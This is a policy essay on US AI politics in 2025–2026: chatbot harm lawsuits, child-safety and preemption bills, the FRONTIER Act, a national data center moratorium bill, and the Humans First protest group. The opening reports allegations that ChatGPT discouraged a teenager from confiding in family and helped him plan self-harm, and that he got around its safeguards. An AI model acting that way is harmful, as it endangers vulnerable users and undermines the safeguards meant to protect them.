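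Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him make plans to harm himself. They also accuse OpenAI of cutting short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to release it before a competing Google product, an accusation that pause activists would recognize. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards in violation of its terms, and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

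The Raine case was still open in September 2026, when NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. The legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In the same week, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August over teenagers and social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although a Republican White House had spent the previous year trying to limit the states' power over AI.

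### Parents as witnesses and lobbyists

Garcia, Adam's father Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who withheld her name testified in September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Raine said that OpenAI should take GPT-4o off the market if it could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. His demand concerned one model already on sale, though it sounds similar to what pause activists want. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and by then it had more capable models to offer instead.

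Other parents went to their state legislators. Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, began using Character.AI at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Police later found that chatbots had sent her unsolicited sexual messages and that she had at first asked them to stop. Montoya's family was among those that settled with the company. She told NPR that she approached Colorado lawmakers about designing a law to make chatbots safer for minors.

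These families could join a movement that already existed. Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths had campaigned for years for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). *Blackburn Joins Parents Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes them still doing so at a Capitol rally in May 2026. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote KOSA with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would give online platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors from features such as endless scrolling. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House.

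The parents are few, but they have influence because they show a great deal of what Charles Tilly called worthiness and commitment. A senator from either party risks little by appearing publicly with them.

### What the parents asked for and what they got

While the lawsuits were under way, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

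California passed the first major law, SB 243, in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a human relationship with a user. Operators must tell users who might otherwise be misled that they are talking to a machine, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis line. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and try to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law sets no minimum age. On the day he signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

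Several states, including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington, considered chatbot bills in 2026, largely modeled on SB 243. NPR found that technology companies were heavily involved in drafting many of the state bills, and that some of those already enacted exempt most of the popular chatbots. Bereaved parents have often persuaded legislators to act, but the companies have had more say over the definitions that determine whether a law applies to ChatGPT.

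The main federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, objects that adults would also have to prove their identity, with documents such as a government ID or bank details, and that courts have found similar laws unconstitutional. Senators have also introduced narrower chatbot bills, such as the SAFE KIDS Act, which Republican John Curtis of Utah sponsored with Democrat Adam Schiff of California (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). As of September 2026, Congress had enacted none of these bills.

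Neither SB 243 nor the GUARD Act restricts the training of frontier models. A company could check every user's age, add a crisis procedure and begin its largest training run the same day. A much broader bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn comes closer because it would give AI developers a duty of care in design and development as well as operation, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. But the duty is to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and a developer might satisfy it by training a model to respond better to a teenager in distress.

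Lawsuits could affect development less directly. If a jury made OpenAI pay for rushing its safety tests, its competitors would have a reason to test longer. They would probably delay some releases, though they could keep doing research and training.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for relief from state rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of $500 million in new broadband money. Center for American Progress (2025) says the wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, and that the resulting backlash led to a compromise five-year ban, which Blackburn cosponsored.

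The compromise already exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, which matters to Tennessee's musicians. But a state could enforce those laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have challenged almost any demanding law on that ground.

The unusual group of opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety organizations, AI safety groups and conservative populists such as Steve Bannon. Many of them cared more about states' rights, or about harms such as deepfakes, than about children and chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that Blackburn dropped her deal a day after negotiating it. She said it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress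 should first pass laws like KOSA. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That margin exaggerates how strongly the Senate opposed the idea. Once Blackburn changed sides, the ban was certain to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Democrats held 47 seats and needed four Republicans, so the outcome depended on a few senators. Children were only one of the concerns Blackburn listed, but her change of mind is the best evidence that child safety affected the outcome, because she had helped write the compromise and could have voted for it.

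The vote also protected rules on frontier AI. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a few weeks earlier. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A five-year ban would have covered both laws, although either state could have kept its law by turning down the money. Senators who wanted to protect children therefore helped save laws about catastrophic risk, though for many of them this was probably incidental.

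Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block states from enforcing AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Members of Congress who opposed putting a ban in the annual defense bill cited the 99 to 1 vote in a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), and the final bill did not include one. On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

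He is probably right about the law, but states may back down before a court decides. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one that EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had other reasons to revise the law, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the change.

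### Can child safety be traded away?

Parents and AI safety groups both opposed the ban in 2025 because it threatened laws they cared about. A narrower proposal could override only the frontier AI laws and leave child safety laws alone, and many of the 2025 allies would then have no reason of their own to object.

Trump's order already pointed in that direction. In it, he asked his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union took this as a hint that the administration might be interested in legislating on child safety (Roll Call, 2026). The order also exempted most state rules on data center infrastructure, another of the most popular causes in AI politics along with child safety. It made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

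Congress took up two versions of the idea in June 2026. The first, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Its own rules for frontier developers closely tracked the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Opponents still talked a good deal about children. Public Citizen named them in the title of *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), and the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "trades away existing and future child safety" laws, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, praised state lawmakers for "fighting for families and communities" and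 ran advertisements in Trahan's state (Roll Call (2026)).

A ban on regulating the development of models would not obviously affect a law like SB 243, which regulates the companies that offer chatbots to the public. The ban's opponents may have feared that courts would read it broadly. They were also using a popular cause to defend a less familiar one, and the sponsors did rewrite the draft.

The second version was a bargain between the White House and Blackburn. The administration would support KOSA, age verification, and a bill against unauthorized digital replicas, and in return Congress would override some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was far from clear which state laws Congress would override. Loesel reports that Blackburn's office described "subject-matter" preemption, which would block state laws only on the topics the package covered. In that case, state laws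 on children and digital replicas would have been most at risk, and the laws on frontier AI might have survived.

Child safety groups disagreed on whether to accept such a deal. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that they were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. But conservative family groups were pressing to add the GUARD Act to the package, according to The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026). A July opinion piece in the same outlet, *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), called a single national standard acceptable if it included strong protections such as a right to sue chatbot companies. These conditions were all about children, so a campaigner for SB 53 could not have counted on these groups to hold out for a law about catastrophic risk.

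The bargain stalled for other reasons. At the end of June the House passed its own children's package without the duty of care that Blackburn and Blumenthal considered essential. Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on July 20 but gave no final endorsement, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026).

Three days later Obernolte and Trahan introduced their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two other members from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill, the clearest example of the trade, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this clause targets state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.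 The bill also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors.

| Proposal | State child safety laws | State frontier safety laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year compromise, June 2025 | Exempt unless unduly burdensome | Blocked in states that took the money | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Law requested in Trump's order, December 2025 | Exempt | Not exempt | Not enacted by late November 2026 |
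| White House talks with Blackburn, June 2026 | Probably overridden in part | Unclear | No final endorsement from Trump in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exempt | Overridden and replaced with federal rules | Under revision in November 2026 |

Lawmakers can therefore separate child safety from frontier safety, and have already written a bill that does. But the FRONTIER Act's federal rules would in some ways be stricter than the state laws they replaced, so "traded away" is too harsh a description of it. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and be audited every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to give a licensed outside evaluator continuing access to their records.

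The bill would also create a limited power to order a pause. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release, or internal use for 90 days at a time. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. SB 53 contains no comparable power. Someone who wants a pause on frontier AI could reasonably accept the loss of state laws in exchange for this power, especially since Capitol Releases published an endorsement calling the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date."

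The state laws would lose force before a new federal office had finished writing its rules, for which the bill allows 180 days. An administration that dislikes regulation could then enforce those rules weakly. Another endorsement of the bill asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready.

In September, Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a Senate bill that would require developers to guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could check whether the bill would spare child safety laws.

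By late November Congress had not overridden any state AI law by statute, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast. That could save strict state laws on frontier AI without help from parents, but somebody would have to decide which law protects people more. That could be difficult if, for example, the state law required faster incident reports but only the federal law required an outside audit.

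## The bill that tied data centers to AI safety

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill that would stop the construction of AI data centers across the country until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills. Anyone who backed the bill only to stop construction would also be backing a demand for those laws. The later FRONTIER Act, by contrast, separated child safety from frontier safety.

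### What the text requires

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begins with findings, which give the reasons for the bill but impose no duties. The first list has ten entries about prominent people. Six concern job losses, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs. Another quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Only one entry concerns a data center, Meta's huge project in Louisiana, and it mentions electricity but not water. A second list, mostly in line with what pause activists argue, collects calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models.

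Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second covers any site, whatever its computers are used for, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. An ordinary rack usually draws less than 10 kilowatts and a rack of advanced AI chips can draw more than 100, so the second test is a rough way of detecting AI hardware.

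In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the policy group Public Knowledge objects that the second test would also cover business and cloud computing sites that have little to do with frontier AI. She is right, but a narrower test would let a company describe its new building as a general cloud facility and fill it with AI chips later.

The ban is stricter than the state and local moratoriums. Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed," so companies would have to stop work on half-finished buildings, which New York's order mostly doesn't affect. The ban on upgrading may matter even more, because if it covers replacing old chips with new ones, companies could add very little computing power anywhere in the country. The bill doesn't define "upgrading," but its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, which suggests that new racks would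 count. The Secretary of Energy could enforce the ban by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and withholding future permits, though the bill sets no fines.

Construction could resume only after Congress had met all the conditions in the table and had expressly ended the moratorium.

| Type of demand | What new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
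| Economic | Policies prevent job displacement, and the public shares in the wealth of AI companies |
| Local and environmental | New or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment; communities can approve or reject them; they receive no subsidies and create union jobs |

The bill would give residents everywhere the veto that people in Southaven lacked when xAI's turbines arrived, and it would give workers protections that no union has come close to winning in a contract. But some of its conditions for ending the moratorium are nearly impossible to meet literally, since no law can ensure that AI displaces no workers. In practice, Congress would decide whether it had done enough, and a later Congress could end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so they are better understood as an opening position in a negotiation.

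The safety condition is weaker than it appears because it requires approval only before a product is released, so a company could train a model of any size and use it internally. If Congress met every condition and lifted the moratorium, the permanent rules would do little about systems that escape control inside the company that built them, which is one of the dangers pause activists worry about most.

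The last part of the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands of Congress. The sponsors say this would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The ban would begin as soon as the bill became law. The United States wouldn't have such laws yet, and probably no other country would either, so the ban would at first block exports to nearly every country, including close allies.

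### How its supporters describe it

Sanders has given different reasons for a moratorium at different times. When he first called for one in December 2025, he cited AI's effects on employment and children's development, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). His February 2026 statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, began with land, water and electricity, went on to job losses, and ended with the fear that AI could escape human control. The March announcement instead opened with safety, describing the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity."

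Purser had based part of her criticism on the February statement, arguing that the order of its points revealed the bill's real basis, ordinary opposition to local construction. She also pointed out that Sanders had claimed Denver's moratorium as vindication, although concerns about land and electricity had prompted it. One reader commented under the essay that she had quoted an outdated press release, and that the newer one and the bill's findings both put AI risk first. Purser answered in Asterisk that she had chosen the public statement deliberately, and that the provisions with legal force focused just as heavily on labor and resources.

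The reader was right about the March announcement, but Purser was right about the provisions, since only the first of the eight requirements in the table mentions humanity's future. Later messages also moved in the direction she described. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) summarized the safety condition in nearly the same words as the March announcement but replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability." The original phrase is still in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), so only her presentation of the bill changed.

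Other supporters hardly mention AI risk. *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of Rep. André Carson, 2026) calls the bill a reasonable pause on the development of new data centers, whereas Sanders's office had called it a reasonable pause to the development of AI. Carson, an Indiana Democrat, talked about the cost of groceries, gas and housing. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for supporters to send to their representatives, covers water, energy bills, climate change and disruption to communities, but doesn't mention concern about extinction.

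### Support in Congress

The bill had almost no chance of passing when Sanders introduced it. *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, called it "all but certain to fail," and four weeks later it had no Senate cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026) reports that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, rejected the idea outright. At the start of July, a House committee was preparing to vote on bills about data centers and energy, but none of them was a moratorium, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*.

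The House version began with ten sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez, and had 15 by the end of August, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). By then, both chambers had only referred the bill to committees. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who was not among the 15, may be the most useful supporter of a national moratorium. He is the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill, and will probably chair it once his party takes control of the House. He wants a halt until data centers no longer harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills," according to his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A law on those subjects might satisfy him even if it didn't require any review of AI products.

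After Democrats won both chambers in November, supporters tried again. At a Food & Water Watch press conference outside the Capitol on November 17, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Free Press Action makes the same demand in its petition *Tell the Incoming Congress*.

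Pending bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. It would then need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the signature of a president who promotes data centers. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed a resolution that Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, describes as a competing vision. She also cites a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centers, but someone can oppose a data center nearby without wanting to stop construction nationwide.

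### How much a moratorium would slow AI

According to Masley, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by only about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that developers build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic. Masley doesn't give the calculation behind the number, but a simple model shows which assumptions would lead to such a short delay.

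Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles in a year, from 100 units to 200, and the United States would receive half of the new units, an average of one per state. If an average state banned data centers and nobody built its unit elsewhere, the world would end the year with 199 units. The ban would cause a delay equal to the time needed to grow from 199 units to 200 at the same rate, which is log₂(200/199) years, or about 63 hours.

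This model gives a delay of 5 to 10 hours if the state expected only 0.08% to 0.16% of the world's new capacity. An average state's ban could also cause so short a delay if AI progress depended only weakly on new data centers. Either is plausible for much of the country, but the estimate would be far too low for a state such as Virginia or Texas if its projects couldn't move elsewhere.

| One-year ban | Capacity at year's end | Delay in computing capacity |
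|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | None |
| Average state | 199 | 63 hours |
| State expecting a tenth of new capacity | 190 | 27 days |
| Whole country, half of blocked capacity built abroad | 175 | 10 weeks |
| Whole country, none built abroad | 150 | 5 months |
| Whole country, and no construction abroad either | 100 | 12 months |

The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumptions. If the United States would have received three-quarters of the new capacity, a national ban with no construction abroad would cause a delay of about eight months instead of five. But under any reasonable assumptions, a national ban has a much larger effect than a ban in one state. It also removes the easiest way around a local ban, which is building elsewhere in the country. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for federal action partly because a project that met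 resistance in Memphis moved across the state line.

These are delays in computing capacity. The delay to frontier AI would probably be shorter, because researchers would keep finding ways to train better models with the same computers, and companies could shift computers from inference to training. For example, a company might use 60 of its 100 units of capacity to serve customers and 40 to train new models. If its capacity had doubled and the split had stayed the same, it would have had 80 units for training. Under a ban, it could still reach 60 by moving 20 units from serving customers to training, which would make up half of the 40-unit loss.

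That would cost the company revenue, and it could do so only once or twice before it had no customers left. But people who use chatbots would probably notice slower service, higher prices or tighter limits well before AI researchers ran short of computers. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, told the Post that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services," which seems a fair warning. Masley, who is very worried about the risks of advanced AI, considers this a bad trade for safety, because the models would keep improving while the public had less experience of what they can do.

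On the other hand, the largest training runs need enormous single sites, and a national freeze would greatly slow their growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. At that pace it would more than triple in a year, so a one-year freeze could leave the largest American site with less than a third of its expected capacity. Masley estimates that perhaps a dozen campuses are used for frontier training, and knew of no local campaign that had blocked one. The federal bill would stop work on all of those in the United States at once.

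### Projects that move abroad

Purser expects companies to respond by building in other countries. Her main example is Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years.

Singapore is a small country with large neighbors, so its experience is only a rough guide to what would happen if the United States stopped building. The Middle Eastern projection suggests that moving abroad would be slow. After five years, the whole region would have less than a third of the capacity that Virginia alone had in 2026. Countries with cheap power would no doubt build faster if American demand suddenly arrived, but they couldn't replace years of American construction within months.

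The export clause is meant to prevent this. Projects in Malaysia or the Gulf need American-designed chips and would be of little use without them. If the clause worked, almost no new capacity would be added outside China, which is close to the scenario in the last row of the table. Masley, who thinks most of the backlash against data centers is useless or harmful for AI safety, accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls could be an exception.

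The clause might not work so well, for two reasons. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, so the clause would depend on how far US export rules reach into sales between other countries. Chinese companies could also keep building with Chinese chips and narrow the American lead. Purser thinks prolonged export controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner. The reader who disputed her use of the press release answered that China is already trying as hard as it can and remains years behind in making advanced chips. Neither offers much evidence, and both agree that American influence over the chip supply is shrinking.

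Purser's better argument is that the bill would use this influence badly. To buy American chips again, a country would need laws comparable to the bill's requirements on wages and electricity prices as well as safety. A government willing to limit dangerous AI might refuse to rewrite its labor law, and the United States would then lose a chance to cooperate on the issue that matters most to pause advocates. An export ban tied only to safety rules would be easier for other countries to accept.

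### Does the bill help or hurt AI safety?

Some people who want a treaty against superintelligence still oppose the moratorium. They expect the public to see it as an environmental measure whatever Sanders says, and they think many environmental claims about data centers are wrong. If people associate AI safety with those claims and with the populist left, a later proposal to limit frontier training could face more hostility.

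The first part of this objection applies more to the campaign than to the bill, whose findings contain no claim about water. Food & Water Watch says in its form letter that AI in the United States could consume more water than 18.5 million households. At the usual 300 gallons per household per day, that is about 5.5 billion gallons a day, nearly nine times the higher estimate for all American data centers in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity. In the same letter, the group expects data centers' energy demand only to triple by 2028, so its water claim looks much too high. A safety group that repeated the claim would risk its credibility for little gain, especially since the complaint about electricity bills is much better supported.

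The worry about partisanship is reasonable too. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, but this bill's requirements for union labor and shared wealth make it very hard for a Republican to support. Purser thought it could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, though she acknowledged it might push Republicans to take the subject more seriously. So far there is little sign of the damage she feared. Republicans joined Democrats in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act four months later, and Republican leaders were negotiating another frontier safety bill in September. The moratorium may have been too unlikely to pass to change anyone's mind.

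Another reader of the Asterisk essay defended the bill as a way to build a coalition, because people who came to it over pollution or jobs would hear about the risks of advanced AI from someone who also took their concerns seriously. The reader compared it to the movement for building more housing, in which free marketers and socialists work together despite disliking each other. The bill's findings include Hinton's warning, but the messages from Pallone, André Carson and Food & Water Watch suggest that its allies have mostly taken up the moratorium without repeating the warning.

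The bill could also be useful as a threat, because a company that fears a national construction ban has a reason to accept safety rules it would otherwise fight. Brad Carson, a former congressman, runs Public First Action, which favors AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. He told the Post that the White House was taking a risk by insisting on very limited regulation. If it failed to get that, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." The threat was weak in March, and the Democratic victories have made it somewhat stronger, though companies can still count on a presidential veto until at least January 2029.

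It is uncertain what companies might offer in return. Most of the bill's supporters talk about power and water, so companies could try to satisfy them by paying for their own electricity, which leading firms had already promised the White House in March. That would weaken the threat without slowing AI training.

In the spring, the first reader called the bill the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering, and Purser partly agreed. That description stopped being true in September, when Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause advanced AI directly and ban superintelligence. Pause advocates can now support the September bill without defending a ban on data center construction.

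## Humans First and the conservative protests against data centers

Few conservatives who disliked data centers could support Sanders's bill. Humans First tried to reach these conservatives in 2026. AI safety researchers set up the group, and a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, soon took over leadership. It is one of the few attempts by safety advocates to use local complaints to build a following on the right.

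### From a safety nonprofit to a Tea Party organizer

Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's program *War Room*, was using the phrase "Humans First" for his views by May 2025. He objects to AI mainly as part of transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits, and doesn't expect it to destroy humanity. That summer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he began discussing a new organization with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang. They run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit known for a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the new group in California in January 2026.

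Humans First was nonpartisan when it launched in March. Alex McCoy led its left coalition and Amy Kremer led its right one. McCoy wants the AI safety movement to ally with people who have more immediate complaints. Dozens of New Yorkers came to a meeting in a church hall that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Allen represented the right there, and one of the organizers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group.

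A month later, Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organization led by Kremer. Explaining the change, she told the Washington Examiner that left and right use different words and work in completely different ways. Transformer suggests another reason, that critics with access to President Trump had been attacking the group's ties to liberal donors. McCoy helped turn the left coalition into a separate organization but was gone by August. Allen, who wanted a group outside both parties, quit over the split. Allen's formal role is unclear. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls him a co-founder, while Transformer describes his part in the planning without giving him a title.

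Kremer had chaired a group that ran national Tea Party bus tours, and she later founded Women for Trump. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, though she did not take part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her to CAIS because she knows how to get ordinary people to a rally. Her record also makes it hard for Trump's supporters to question her loyalty to him.

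### Who pays for it

CAIS is the only firmly identified funder of Humans First. It lent the group start-up money and expected repayment from later donations. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she declined to give the amount. The group did not answer a question about other funders. Public filings may not identify any other funders, because a nonprofit founded in January 2026 would normally file its first annual tax return in 2027, and the public version usually omits donors' names.

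Critics are more interested in where CAIS got its own money. By early 2024 it had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, finances the foundation. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

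Open Philanthropy gave grants to CAIS, but nobody has shown that the loan to Humans First came out of them, so the Washington Examiner goes beyond the evidence when it states that the group's early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Kremer says her group has taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. She may well be right, but Humans First still owes its existence to an organization that his foundation helped fund.

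### The charge of a hidden left-wing network

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, wrote that Humans First was astroturf, a campaign that imitates a grassroots movement while hiding its sponsors. Elon Musk and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised his article on X, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. In June The Daily Wire accused the group of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to set up its protests.

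After the July protests, critics cited some of the organizers as further evidence. Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, reported for Fox News that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with Democrats. The same day, Amy Curtis of the conservative site Townhall claimed that these people were "behind Humans First" and called its conservative label a lie. Her article, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), also appeared on radio station WCBM's website.

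Her evidence is that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party organized one protest near Chicago, a congressional candidate affiliated with the party organized another, and protesters in Gilroy, California, held signs against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). This shows who ran or attended a few local events, but not who controls the organization. Several of its new staff and advisers had worked for Trump, and its Texas director had signed alternate ballots certifying that he won Georgia in 2020.

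The group had also been public about its openness to the left. A month before the protests, it said that anyone could take part, although it mainly wanted to rally conservatives, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Curtis also promoted the Innovation Council, which supports Trump's AI plan and does not have to name its own donors, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*

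Humans First's spokesman, Chris Barron, answered that Trump's movement had also grown by converting people into Republican voters (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026)). This fairly answers the complaint about the protesters, but it doesn't address the group's origins. The New Republic describes those origins as ordinary coalition-building, because the safety advocates started the group and then handed it to conservatives. A conservative who joined without knowing that an AI safety nonprofit had set it up could still reasonably feel misled.

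### The protests of July 18

When Humans First announced its day of protest in June, it had rallies planned in at least 13 places in five states. The group counted 142 protests in 42 states on the day, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). It mostly posted about the date on social media and invited local groups to sign up, which is probably why the number grew so fast.

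Total turnout is unknown, and Barron had no figure that weekend. Two reporters independently visited the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where residents opposed CoreWeave's planned data center. Transformer counted more than 30 protesters, and The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* reported dozens. Wildfire smoke and flash floods may have kept others at home. Fox, which Curtis quotes, looked at footage of five protests and found them all sparsely attended, but its article was critical and it may have picked weak examples.

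If the protests drew an average of 30 people, about 4,300 took part nationwide; if they drew 100, about 14,000 did. Even an average of ten would mean a total of 1,420, several times the crowd at Stop the AI Race in March. That comparison favors Humans First, because attending a protest in your own town is much easier than traveling to San Francisco. None of these totals would come close to the turnout of the Tea Party, which Kremer repeatedly invokes. The day was unusual for how many places held protests.

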